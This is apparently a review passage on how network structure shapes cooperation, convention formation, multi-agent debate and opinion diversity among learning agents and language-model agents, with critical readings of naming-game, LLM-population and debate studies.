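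Splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own shared network, made the outcome less sensitive to strong exploration. But these agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to set the threshold for collapse at 15% cooperation instead of 55%. Grouping is therefore not clearly an improvement. Giving the shared network information about how far training had progressed and how much agents were exploring worked better.

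### Language models in networked dilemmas

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced the people in the 2012 experiment with language models. They first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice and found very different levels of cooperation. They then used a version of Llama 4 to compare networks, because its average cooperation was closest to that of the people.

It cooperated 29.1% of the time on the lattice and 31.4% on the uneven network, so hubs barely raised cooperation, as with people. The agents saw payoffs divided by the number of links, so this again does not test Santos and Pacheco's mechanism. When the researchers redrew the links every round, the gap grew to 12 percentage points (23.8% on the lattice and 36.1% on the uneven network), although no lasting clusters could form.

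Model agents also behaved differently from people when their average cooperation rates were similar. On the lattice, cooperation rates varied much less between agents than between people (standard deviation 0.07 versus 0.17). The agents also reacted differently to their neighbours, especially after cooperating themselves. A match with the human average is therefore weak evidence that a change to the graph would affect people as it affects the agents.

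*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) compared graphs of nearly equal density, using 50 agents that ran on a small Llama model. Each agent had one of 16 personality descriptions and chose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour. The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated.

| Graph | Links | Clustering | Average path length | Cooperation, 20 rounds | Cooperation, 100 rounds |
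|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 100 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 48% | 52% |
| WS, a tenth rewired | 100 | 0.34 | 3.6 | 46% | 46% |
| WS, half rewired | 100 | 0.14 | 3.0 | 37% | 44% |
| BA, m = 2 | 96 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 42% | 47% |

Qiu's results don't support the paper's conclusion that shortcuts let defectors break up the clusters of cooperators that a regular lattice protects. The regular graph had the lowest clustering of the four networks. A ring lattice in which each agent has four neighbours has a clustering coefficient of 0.5, so this was probably a random regular graph, made up almost entirely of shortcuts. It came first in repeated runs too, but protected clusters can't be the reason.

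Equal degrees are a possible explanation, as with the shared policy, but they can't account for the whole ranking, because the BA graph had the most unequal degrees and still did slightly better than the WS graph with half its links rewired.

Personality had a much larger effect than the graph. In separate two-player games, agents with a "feeling" personality cooperated 76% of the time, and those with a "thinking" personality 22%. Qiu also gave the five best-connected agents of a BA graph the same personality. Cooperation was 67.5% when these agents were a sociable, feeling type, 28% when they were a commanding, thinking type, and 43.8% when personalities were random.

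Qiu calls this "hub determinism", but part of the effect comes simply from how many games the hubs play. By the square-root rule for BA graphs, the five hubs together would have about 46 links, so they would take part in almost half of the 96 games in each round. Changing how they play changes those games directly, even if no other agent reacts. Measuring cooperation only on links that don't involve a hub would show how far their influence spreads.

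## Settling on a convention, and overturning it

Two agents that use different names for the same object both lose, and it hardly matters which name they settle on. In such a coordination game, unlike in a social dilemma, no agent gains at a neighbour's expense. The difficulty is choosing one of several equally good options without anyone in charge. Neighbours also can't compromise by averaging their choices, as they can with numerical estimates.

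The time a group needs to agree grows with its size at about the same rate on random (ER), small-world (WS) and scale-free (BA) graphs, and much more slowly than on a ring. Hubs matter more once a convention exists, because a small committed minority that occupies them can overturn it. Most of the advantage of holding the hubs seems to come from how often they interact.

### Conventions among simple learners

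In *On the Emergence of Social Conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) studied agents that follow the "highest current reward" rule. Each agent repeatedly meets a partner and chooses A or B. In the simplest version, both gain a point if their choices match and lose a point if they don't. The agent adds up what each action earned in its recent games and switches if the other action has the higher total. An agent that remembers only its last two games switches when the same action has failed in both.

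Kittock, in *Emergent Conventions and the Structure of Multiagent Systems*, from a 1993 lecture series, tested this kind of learner on different graphs. The number of interactions needed for agreement grew as N³ on ring lattices, where N is the number of agents, and as N log N in fully connected groups. Doubling the group therefore multiplies the interactions needed by eight on a ring lattice, but by only slightly more than two when everyone can meet.

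Delgado's *Emergence of social conventions in complex networks* (2002) extended the comparison to small-world and scale-free graphs and measured the time until 90% of agents used the same action. Agents reached that level much faster on both kinds of graph than on regular graphs with the same average number of links, and as fast on scale-free graphs as on fully connected ones.

Delgado's explanation doesn't depend on hubs, although this result looks like evidence for them. It requires only that each agent's neighbours are a fair sample of the whole group, which is roughly true in any random graph. In a WS graph with few rewired links, most of an agent's neighbours come from the same stretch of the ring, so they are a poor sample. An ER graph should do about as well as a scale-free one, but Delgado did not include one.

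Other learners have done worse on scale-free graphs. In *Emergence of conventions through social learning*, agents always reached a single convention on random, fully connected and ring networks, but formed stable rival conventions on a scale-free network. Sugawara trained pairs of agents to resolve conflicts on various complex networks and found that the agents sometimes learned actions that worked locally but never reached a common convention.

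### The naming game

The naming game lets agents invent as many names as they like. In the minimal version, which Baronchelli (2017) explains in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, all agents start without a name for some object and repeat three steps:

1. A random agent becomes the speaker and picks one of its neighbours as the hearer.
2. The speaker chooses at random from the names it knows, or invents one if it knows none.
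3. If the hearer already knows that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it to its list.

Suppose agent 1 invents the name "ba" and tells it to agent 2, and then agent 3 tells agent 2 the name "lo". Agent 2 now knows both names. If it next speaks to agent 1 and happens to choose "ba", both keep only "ba". If it chooses "lo", agent 1 also knows both names.

In a fully connected group of N agents, agents rarely meet the same partner twice early on. Together they invent about N/2 names. Each agent's list of names grows until the lists overlap enough for frequent successes, and the group then reaches agreement quite suddenly.

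On a ring, neighbours meet again and again, so they soon agree with each other but not with agents further away. Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues showed in *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games* that the ring breaks up into domains, within each of which agents use the same name. Interactions at the border between two domains can shift it either way, so borders drift at random, and a domain disappears when the borders on its two sides meet. If a round is N interactions, where N is the number of agents, their estimate of the drift implies that a border typically needs about 23,000 rounds to move 100 places. In a group twice the size, borders have to move twice as far, which takes four times as many rounds, and each round contains twice as many interactions. The number of interactions needed for the whole ring to agree therefore grows like N³, as it did for Kittock's learners.

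Shortcuts break this pattern. In *Agreement dynamics on small-world networks*, Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues rewired a ring lattice with eight neighbours per agent. Domains formed and grew as before until they reached the typical distance between shortcuts, about 1/q agents for a rewiring probability q. Shortcuts then slowed this growth for a while by stalling nearby borders. With more shortcuts, more agents between the domains knew several names, and a final burst of agreement among these agents brought the whole group to a single name. Doubling q cut the total time by more than half. In *Naming Games in Two-Dimensional and Small-World-Connected Random Geometric Networks* (2011), where shortcuts join agents scattered over a plane, doubling the density of shortcuts cut the time by about 40%.

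The same research group compared ER and BA graphs in *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* (Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues). On both, the number of interactions grew as N^1.4 for groups of 1,000 to 50,000 agents with an average of four neighbours each. The table applies these growth rates to a group ten times as large.

| Graph | Interactions until agreement | In a group ten times as large | Most names per agent, on average |
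|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | N³ | 1,000 times as many | Does not grow with N |
| Square grid | N² | 100 times as many | Does not grow with N |
| WS, few links rewired | About N^1.4 | 25 times as many | Does not grow with N |
| ER | About N^1.4 | 25 times as many | Does not grow with N |
| BA | About N^1.4 | 25 times as many | Does not grow with N |
| Fully connected | About N^1.5 | 32 times as many | Grows like √N |

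These exponents describe how the time to reach agreement grows with network size, not how quickly a network of a given size agrees. The measured exponent of 1.4 has an uncertainty of 0.1, so the sparse random graphs may scale no better than the fully connected one. At a fixed size, denser ER and BA graphs agreed sooner. More clustering at the same density slowed agreement, because links within a triangle often join agents that already use the same name.

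Hubs don't change the growth rate, but they listen much more often than they speak. Every agent is equally likely to become the speaker, who then picks a neighbour as the hearer, and a hub is a neighbour of many agents. In a graph with four neighbours on average, an agent with 40 listens about ten times for every time it speaks. It collects names from many parts of the graph and later passes them on. When Dall'Asta and colleagues reversed the order, so that a random hearer picked the speaker, hubs did most of the talking and the group agreed faster.

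Agreement can be slow even when paths are short. A BA graph with m = 1 is a tree, with only one route between any two agents. Agreement on such graphs was slow, much as on a lattice. This could explain the rival conventions on the scale-free network mentioned earlier, if that network was similarly sparse. Dall'Asta and colleagues also tested 100 fully connected communities joined by single links. Each community settled on its own name and kept it for a long time, and for longer in larger systems.

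People also seem to need more contact than simulated agents to settle on a convention. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) had groups of people play the naming game. A common name emerged when anyone could meet anyone, but not on a ring lattice or on a random network with four neighbours each. This may be because people can play far fewer rounds than simulated agents.

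### Memory and fragmentation

An agent in the naming game forgets every other name after one success. A language model instead chooses using a written record of past games, and the designer sets the record's length. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found that the effect of a longer record depends on the graph.

Each group had 16 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and connected by one of the eight graphs from Mason and Watts's search experiment, in which every agent has three neighbours. In each interaction, two neighbours chose one of ten letters at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Depending on the run, agents saw their last two, five or ten interactions. There were 18 runs for each combination of graph and memory length, or 432 in total, each with 1,600 interactions.

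Four of the graphs are "decentralized", with shorter paths and less clustering, and the other four are "centralized". The name "centralized" is slightly misleading because no agent in these graphs is a hub. They consist of clusters joined by a few bridge agents, and many of the shortest paths pass through those agents.

| Games remembered | Interactions to settle, decentralized | Interactions to settle, centralized | Final matches, decentralized | Final matches, centralized |
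|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 482 | 284 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 615 | 190 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Longer memory slowed settling in decentralized graphs and greatly sped it up in centralized ones. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert treat a run as settled once the number of letters in use stays no more than half a letter above its final level, so a group can settle without agreeing on one letter. Centralized groups ended with more letters than decentralized ones. With a long memory, each cluster quickly fixed on a letter, and different clusters often fixed on different letters.

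Some of the speed-up may come from the measure itself, since a group that ends with several letters has fewer to eliminate. But this can't explain all of it, because longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of graph, yet slowed settling in the decentralized ones.

The fragments may also be temporary. The runs allowed about 67 interactions per link, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert considered ample because of the N^1.4 result. But that result gives only a growth rate, not the number of interactions needed, and it comes from graphs with short paths. In two of the centralized graphs, the most distant agents are nine steps apart, so domains may merge slowly, as they do on a ring.

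Bridge agents had the most trouble coordinating, because their neighbours on different sides used different letters. In a statistical model of the results, an agent matched its partners about 5 to 7 percentage points less often if the fraction of shortest routes passing through it was 0.1 above its graph's average. Clustering helped individual agents. An agent with one extra link among its three neighbours succeeded 8 to 13 points more often, and the benefit was largest with long memory.

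Among the three standard families, a WS graph with few rewired links is most like the centralized graphs, so it should fragment more than an ER graph of the same density. That prediction is based on games played by a single language model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the recorded histories to two other models, which chose the same letter about 95% of the time, but did not rerun the game with those models.

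### Language-model policies in large populations

Querying a language model for every choice is too expensive for large groups. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead reused policies from earlier work on Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The earlier researchers had shown each model every possible record of up to five games with two words and measured how likely it was to choose each word. There are only 1,365 such records, so a lookup table can replace the model. In the earlier tests, these tables closely reproduced the behaviour of live models.

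Passaro and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using 11 word pairs such as he/she and tall/short. In each interaction, the two agents on a randomly chosen link each choose a word from the pair at the same time. A round has as many interactions as there are agents. A population has reached consensus when more than 98% of recent choices match. They ran each combination of model, word pair, graph and size 1,000 times, or 300 times with 100,000 agents.

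The table describes their four graphs for 10,000 agents.

| Graph | Neighbours per agent | Average | Nearest standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9,999 | 9,999 | The same |
| Heterogeneous power law | 4 to 100, with hubs | 8.64 | BA |
| Near-homogeneous power law | Mostly 4 or 5 | 4.76 | ER |
| Random regular | 4 | 4 | ER |

None of the four graphs is a small-world graph, and the three sparse ones only resemble BA and ER graphs. To make the power-law graphs, the program draws a degree for every agent and then joins the agents at random, whereas a BA graph grows by preferential attachment. In the heterogeneous graph, the share of agents with degree k falls like 1/k^2.5, more slowly than the 1/k^3 of a BA graph, but no agent has more than 100 neighbours. ER graphs have more varied degrees than the two homogeneous graphs and can contain isolated agents.

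The heterogeneous graph also has more than twice as many links as the random regular graph, so a difference in their results may come from density rather than hubs.

For GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, the fully connected population was fastest, followed by the heterogeneous, near-homogeneous and random regular graphs. This is also their order from most to least dense. Density matters, because with four neighbours per agent, QwQ populations on random regular graphs took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as fully connected ones, but with 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long. Passaro and colleagues ran random regular graphs with 8 and 10 neighbours too, and comparing these with the heterogeneous graph would show the effect of hubs at nearly equal density.

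Llama's speed order differed from the other models' for eight word pairs, and for three of those it was completely reversed.

Hubs coordinated only slightly earlier than other agents. In a typical case, agents with four or five neighbours needed about 1.5 times as many rounds as hubs to reach the same success rate. By then, hubs had taken part in about eight times as many interactions, so they learned much less from each one.

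### When the graph changes the outcome

The graph rarely affected which word won. Excluding two Llama pairs that did not always reach consensus, the same word won most runs under all conditions in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In fully connected populations, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with larger populations. On random regular graphs, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" also reversed between the two types of graph. The reversal became stronger in larger populations, so chance in small groups can't explain it.

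Sparse graphs could also produce consensus where fully connected ones failed. With the pair young/old, fully connected Llama populations of 1,000 or more stayed divided between the two words in every run. On the random regular and near-homogeneous graphs, they reached consensus in every run at all four sizes. The random regular graph was faster, taking 64 rounds with 1,000 agents and 79 with 100,000. With the other pair, more/less, only the random regular graph produced any consensus, in 10% of runs with 1,000 agents and in no runs with more agents.

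On the heterogeneous graph, only 7% of the young/old runs with 1,000 agents reached consensus, and none did in larger populations. Hubs may have caused this, but density may have too. In random regular graphs of 200 agents, agreement on young/old took 51 rounds with four neighbours per agent and 2,160 when every agent was connected to every other. Much of the slowdown was already visible at around 13 neighbours. A random regular graph with about nine neighbours per agent would be a fairer comparison for the heterogeneous graph.

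To find out why sparse graphs helped, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every interaction while keeping each agent's number of neighbours the same. With reshuffling, neither Llama pair reached consensus in any run, on either homogeneous graph, at any size. A third pair, which had not had trouble reaching consensus, still reached it. Having few neighbours therefore helps the Llama pairs only if the neighbours stay the same long enough to reach local agreement.

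This also helps explain why the winners are reversed. When everyone has the same number of neighbours, constantly reshuffling them makes each partner a random member of the population, as in a fully connected group. Any difference between a large random regular graph and a fully connected one must therefore come from agents keeping the same neighbours.

However, lasting neighbours usually delay consensus. On the heterogeneous graph, reshuffling sped up 31 of the 42 combinations that always reached consensus and slowed down only three. The ten slowest became 45% faster. Local agreement slows a population that would have reached consensus anyway, although it helps one that would otherwise stay divided.

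### Overturning a convention

To test how stable a convention is, Passaro and colleagues started with populations of 10,000 agents who all used the same word and remembered five successful games with it. They then replaced some agents with committed ones that always chose the other word. They defined the critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that converts the population in at least half of 200 runs.

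The table shows the median critical mass over all models, word pairs and directions of change.

| Graph | Committed agents at hubs | At random | At low-degree agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneous power law | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Near-homogeneous power law | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

On the heterogeneous graph, overturning the convention takes 1,600 stubborn agents in random positions but only 260 at the hubs. An attacker only needs to place these agents where they have many neighbours, and doesn't have to break into any agent or send harmful instructions.

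How often hubs play can explain almost all of their advantage. When each interaction uses a random link, an agent's share of the games is proportional to its number of neighbours. On the heterogeneous graph, the best-connected 2.6% of agents have about 16% of all link ends, and the 34.9% with the fewest neighbours have about 17%. So at all three thresholds, an ordinary agent meets a committed partner about one time in six. The same calculation for the near-homogeneous graph gives about 13% for each placement.

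A committed hub is therefore probably no more persuasive in a single game than any other committed agent. One could test this by picking a random agent first and then one of its neighbours. Hubs would play less often under that rule, so the critical mass of committed hubs should rise.

The medians hide large differences between words. With QwQ and the pair young/old, committed agents placed at the hubs had to make up 98% of all agents to overturn the convention in one direction, but less than 0.1% in the other. In a few Llama cases, the starting convention collapsed without any committed agents.

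The graph also matters when the committed agents are in random positions. The next table gives the median critical mass for the "strong" word, which usually wins in a fully connected population, and for the "weak" one.

| Model | Established word | Random regular | Near-homogeneous | Heterogeneous | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
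| Phi-4 | Strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In five of the eight rows, conventions were clearly easier to overturn on sparser graphs, so tests on fully connected populations would overestimate how robust they are. One likely reason is that committed agents are unevenly spread around a sparse graph. If 13% of agents are committed, about one ordinary agent in 12 has at least two committed agents among its four neighbours. Such an agent hears the rival word in half or more of its games and may switch early, then help convert its other neighbours. In a fully connected population, every agent hears the rival word in about 13% of its games.

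Llama's strong words showed the opposite pattern and were hardest to overturn on the random regular graph. Keeping the same neighbours can evidently protect a convention or make it easier to overturn, depending on how a model responds to mixed signals.

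## Exchanging messages: groups of language models

Agents in a naming game exchange single words, but language models can also send each other whole answers, arguments and plans. The graph determines whose text each model reads. Ring, small-world and random graphs give almost the same accuracy in debates over exam questions when every agent reads the same number of messages. The graph has a clearer effect on cost, and possibly on how long a group keeps different opinions. None of the main studies compares ER, WS and BA graphs at equal density.

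### How text travels over a graph

Most of these experiments use some form of debate:

1. Every agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads its neighbours' latest answers and writes a new answer of its own.
3. Step 2 repeats for a number of rounds, and the group's answer is the one that most agents give at the end.

The agents usually all run on the same model. Their first answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random.

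The model's parameters stay fixed, so these agents don't learn the way NetES or TAPE agents do. They adapt in context, as their neighbours' text becomes part of the prompt and changes which answers the model is likely to give. This adaptation disappears when the conversation ends, unless someone stores the text.

The graph also affects how much a group costs to run, because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word) and an agent with more neighbours reads more. In each round, a fully connected group of eight agents reads 8 × 7 = 56 answers, while a ring of eight reads 8 × 2 = 16. Experiments that compare graphs of different density therefore also vary how much the agents read.

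### Sparse debate

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested how much agents need to read of one another's messages. Six GPT-3.5 agents debated school maths problems on graphs where each agent had the same number of neighbours.

| Answers read per round | Accuracy, algebra | Accuracy, GSM8K word problems | Input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
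| 5 (fully connected) | 64.0% | 84.5% | – |
| 4 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 13–15% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 29% |
| 2 (ring) | 66.0% | 84.5% | 42–44% |

Cost fell steadily as the graph became sparser, but accuracy varied without a trend. Each test had only 100 questions, so the largest difference from the fully connected group is three or four questions. It is safe to conclude that the ring was about as accurate as the fully connected group and much cheaper.

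To study why extra messages don't always help, Li and colleagues also gave a single agent between two and five prepared solutions to a problem and varied how many were correct. Seeing more solutions helped when most were correct but misled the agent when most were wrong. Dense links should therefore help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, where they spread a common mistake. Sparse groups also took longer to agree, much like the slow networks in group search.

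One of their experiments placed six agents in a star network. Five ran on a weak model, Mistral 7B, and one ran on GPT-3.5. The agents judged which of two replies was less harmful. Accuracy was 67.0% with the stronger model in the centre and 65.8% with it at the edge. A hub may therefore help a little if the best agent occupies it.

### Can eight agents form a small world?

In *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared four graphs in debates among eight GPT-4o-mini agents: a fully connected graph, a ring, a ring with a few links rewired as shortcuts (the small-world graph), and a graph whose links changed at random in every round. The random graph had the highest accuracy and the lowest cost on several of the tasks. The small-world graph was nearly as accurate, and agreement among its agents grew more smoothly, while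 agreement on the random graph fluctuated and sometimes declined. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts stabilize reasoning, but they show the smoother growth in agreement only for GSM8K.

This was probably not a small-world effect, because eight agents are even fewer than the 12 in the earlier example. A plain ring has no clustering for rewiring to preserve. Adding neighbours doesn't help, because a ring lattice this small is never more clustered than an ER graph of the same density. With four neighbours each, the lattice has a clustering of 0.5 and the ER graph 0.57. With six, the figures are 0.8 and 0.86.

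Rewiring doesn't reliably shorten paths either. The average path length on a ring of eight agents is 2.3. Moving one end of one link to a random agent raises it to about 2.5 on average, because this opens the ring and often leaves a long tail. Adding a link straight across the ring would lower it to 2.0, but would also give the two agents it connects more messages to read.

The same group ran a fairer comparison in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which each of the eight agents read exactly two others in every round, whatever the graph. The table gives averages over five sets of questions, for debates of 14 rounds unless otherwise stated.

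| Whose answers an agent reads | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| The same two neighbours on a ring | 76.3% | 57,250 |
| One ring neighbour and one random agent | 77.1% | 57,520 |
| Two random agents | 76.9% | 57,380 |
| Two agents chosen by a trained method | 76.3% | 57,590 |
| Two random agents, stopping after round 3 | 77.3% | 12,360 |

When agents read the same number of messages, random links no longer cost less than the others. Their lower cost in the 2025 study therefore probably came from agents reading fewer messages, perhaps because they sometimes drew the same partner twice.

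The differences in accuracy are tiny. Most of the reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with three runs of 50 questions per task, although Wang and colleagues describe five runs. With three runs, the ring and the small-world rule would differ by six correct answers out of 750.

Stopping early saved nearly four-fifths of the tokens without lowering average accuracy. By round 3, an agent on a ring can have heard from only four of the seven others, directly or indirectly. Answers therefore don't need to reach the whole group, which helps explain why path length matters so little here.

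Wang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. For that model, accuracy with ring links and with random links differed by less than one percentage point on all three tasks. Debating for longer did not help it. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was 58.7% after three rounds and 54.7% after 14. Longer debate did help GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, where stopping early lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 91.3%.

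### The claim that irregular graphs are better

A better-known result seems to favour random graphs. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024), agents improve a draft as it moves through a network called MacNet. An agent at each node writes, and an agent at each link criticizes. The links are directed and never form a loop, and agents pass on only the latest draft.

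The main comparison used GPT-3.5 and networks of about four nodes. Random graphs, which the researchers made by deleting links from a fully connected graph, gave the highest average quality over four tasks.

| Network | Average quality | MMLU (multiple choice) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.652 | 69% | 52% |
| Fully connected | 0.632 | 68% | 51% |
| Star | 0.627 | 45% | 55% |
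| Chain | 0.608 | 66% | 37% |
| Tree | 0.602 | 34% | 49% |
| Layered | 0.563 | 28% | 49% |
| Single agent, reasoning step by step | 0.576 | 35% | 61% |

Qian and colleagues suggest that random links create small-world shortcuts. Such shortcuts can't explain results from four nodes, where even a chain has an average path length of only 1.7. The random graph's lead over the fully connected one is small compared with the differences between tasks. The layered network did about as well on MMLU questions as random guessing among four options, and the single agent wrote better code than any of the networks.

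How agents merge drafts may matter more than path length. Qian and colleagues reversed the links in some networks and found that quality usually dropped when one agent had to merge more drafts.

The networks also differ in how often they call the model. Each link needs at least two exchanges, so a fully connected network of four nodes, with six links, needs twice as many as a chain, with three. Qian and colleagues tested whether single agents improve when given as many calls. Taking a majority vote among repeated answers added only 0.9% and stopped helping at about eight agents. Extra calls alone don't seem to explain MacNet's advantage over one agent, but this test did not compare one graph with another.

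### Tasks that need the graph

Any agent in these debates could answer the question alone. The tasks in AgentsNet, the benchmark by Grötschla and colleagues, can't be solved without communication:

- In colouring, agents sort themselves into groups so that no two neighbours are in the same one.
- In matching, agents pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain.
- In vertex cover, they choose coordinators so that every link has one at either end, with none to spare.
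- In leader election, exactly one agent must declare itself leader.
- In consensus, all agents must choose the same number, 0 or 1.

The first three tasks depend mainly on an agent's surroundings, while the last two involve the whole group. For these two, agents get 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of steps between the two agents farthest apart, so messages have time to cross the graph. A solution counts only if it is entirely correct.

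The main benchmark has 27 graphs, with three small-world, three scale-free and three geometric graphs at each of three sizes. The geometric graphs link points that are close together on a plane. Grötschla and colleagues left out ER graphs because they resemble real networks less.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 80% of all cases. It reached consensus in 99% and elected a leader in 89%, but found a valid colouring in only 62%. Success generally fell as groups grew, and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost no cases with 100 agents. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

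The transcripts show how mistakes spread. In one fully connected group of four, three agents had already worked out who should be coordinators. The fourth then wrongly announced that the graph was a star with itself at the centre, and two of the others believed it.

Grötschla and colleagues average their scores over the three types of graph. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) reran the tasks once per setting and reported the scores for each type separately. The table shows their results for 100 agents.

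| Graph | Rounds | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Tokens, colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 15 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10.4 million |
| Scale-free | 11 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 5.7 million |
| Geometric | 18–19 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.80 | 18.1 million |

Orogat and colleagues recommend scale-free graphs for such local tasks because they cost least. This advantage comes largely from the rule that sets the number of rounds. If agents reread their whole conversation every round, as in AgentsNet, the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Running 15 rounds instead of 11 should then cost 1.86 times as much. The small-world graph, which ran for 15 rounds, cost 1.83 times as much as the scale-free graph, which ran for 11. With 50 agents, both graphs ran for 11 rounds and cost about the same. Local tasks may not need more rounds on graphs with longer paths, so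 using the same number for every graph could remove most of the saving.

The colouring scores are hard to compare too. They appear to give credit for partly correct solutions, probably by counting the links whose two agents chose different groups. The number of available groups is one more than the highest degree, so a hub makes the task easier for every agent. The largest hub in a BA graph of 100 agents with m = 2 has about 20 neighbours, by the square-root rule. Agents choosing at random among 21 groups would avoid a clash on 95% of links. In a WS graph, where the highest degree might be six, random choices among seven groups would avoid a clash on only 86%.

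Orogat and colleagues also conclude that only fully connected groups reliably reach consensus, because sparse graphs split into clusters that can't merge. But they run enough rounds for every message to cross the graph. In Grötschla and colleagues' tests, several models reached consensus in at least 99% of cases on the same types of graph, with up to 16 agents. The failures may therefore be due more to the model Orogat and colleagues used, or to the difficulty of keeping track of long conversations, than to the graph.

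### Losing different opinions

Agreement is useful when a question has a right answer, but on political questions it may only mean that the group has lost its variety. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in groups of 25 agents that discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections for ten rounds. The agents had different jobs and opinions, with both sides equally strong at the start. All agents in a group ran on the same small open model, one of three with 7–8 billion parameters.

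A separate model rated the opinion in each agent's text on a scale from −1 to 1. The variance of these ratings measured the group's diversity and averaged 0.573 after the first round. As a control, the same agents spent ten rounds alone, each rereading only its own last statement.

| Condition | Neighbours per agent | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss | Runs in which one side disappeared |
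|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.324 | 44% | – |
| Small-world (WS, a tenth rewired) | 6 | 0.165 | 70% | 12 of 36 |
| Two blocks | 6.4–7.1 | 0.097 | 82% | 20 of 36 |
| Fully connected | 24 | 0.075 | 86% | 21 of 36 |

In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less variety than the same agents did alone. The grouped agents' mean distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, instead of the agents converging on a middle position as agents that average numbers would. The solitary agents' mean distance fell to 0.60.

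The small-world groups kept significantly more variety than the fully connected ones (p = 0.022), but their agents read a quarter as many messages. The difference in variety was not significant when Fadel and colleagues measured it using the agents' self-declared opinions (p = 0.11).

A better test of shape is to compare the small-world (WS) graph with the block graph, which has two communities with random links inside and between them. The two have nearly the same density. A WS graph with 25 agents and six neighbours each has clustering of about 0.44, compared with 0.25 in an ER graph, so it has some small-world character. The small-world groups kept more variety than the block groups, though the difference just missed significance (p = 0.051). This fits the idea that slow spread preserves alternatives, but Fadel and colleagues drew only three graphs of each kind, and the block graphs had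 slightly more links.

The timing of the loss is also compatible with an effect of network shape. Fadel and colleagues stress that 62–69% of the groups' total loss of variance occurred by round 2, but the control agents, which worked on their own, had lost almost as much by then. The groups' variance was only about 0.02 to 0.06 below the control at round 2, but 0.16 to 0.25 below it by round 10. Most of the loss caused by interaction therefore came after round 2, when opinions could travel beyond direct neighbours.

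Changing how agents read messages had about as large an effect as changing the graph. In the most successful of three methods, agents saw arguments without names, were shown disappearing views again, and changed their opinion only if they would do so whichever order the arguments came in. This kept 0.113 more variance on average, while the gap between the small-world and fully connected groups was 0.090.

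### What the comparisons held fixed

All seven studies used the same model when comparing graphs, but they controlled other things less consistently.

| Study | Agents | Messages read per round | Rounds | Comparison without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6 | 2 to 5 | Same for all graphs | Single agents, tokens not matched |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | 8 | Differ between graphs | Same for all graphs | None |
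| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 8 | Always 2 | Same for all graphs | None in the main results |
| Qian and colleagues | About 4 nodes | Differ between graphs | Depend on links | Single agents, some with equal calls |
| Grötschla and colleagues | 4 to 16, some up to 100 | Differ between graphs | Depend on size or path length | None |
| Orogat and colleagues | 4 to 100 | Differ between graphs | Depend on path length | None |
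| Fadel and colleagues | 25 | 6 to 24 | 10 | Same agents alone |

Only the 2026 debate study matched the number of messages exactly, and it found that the graph had almost no effect. Its main results don't include a comparison with a majority vote among the eight first answers, which needs no graph and takes far less computation, so it is unclear how much the debate itself contributed. *Cognitive Cells*, another 2026 paper, notes in its review of earlier work that debate does not always beat a well-tuned single model.

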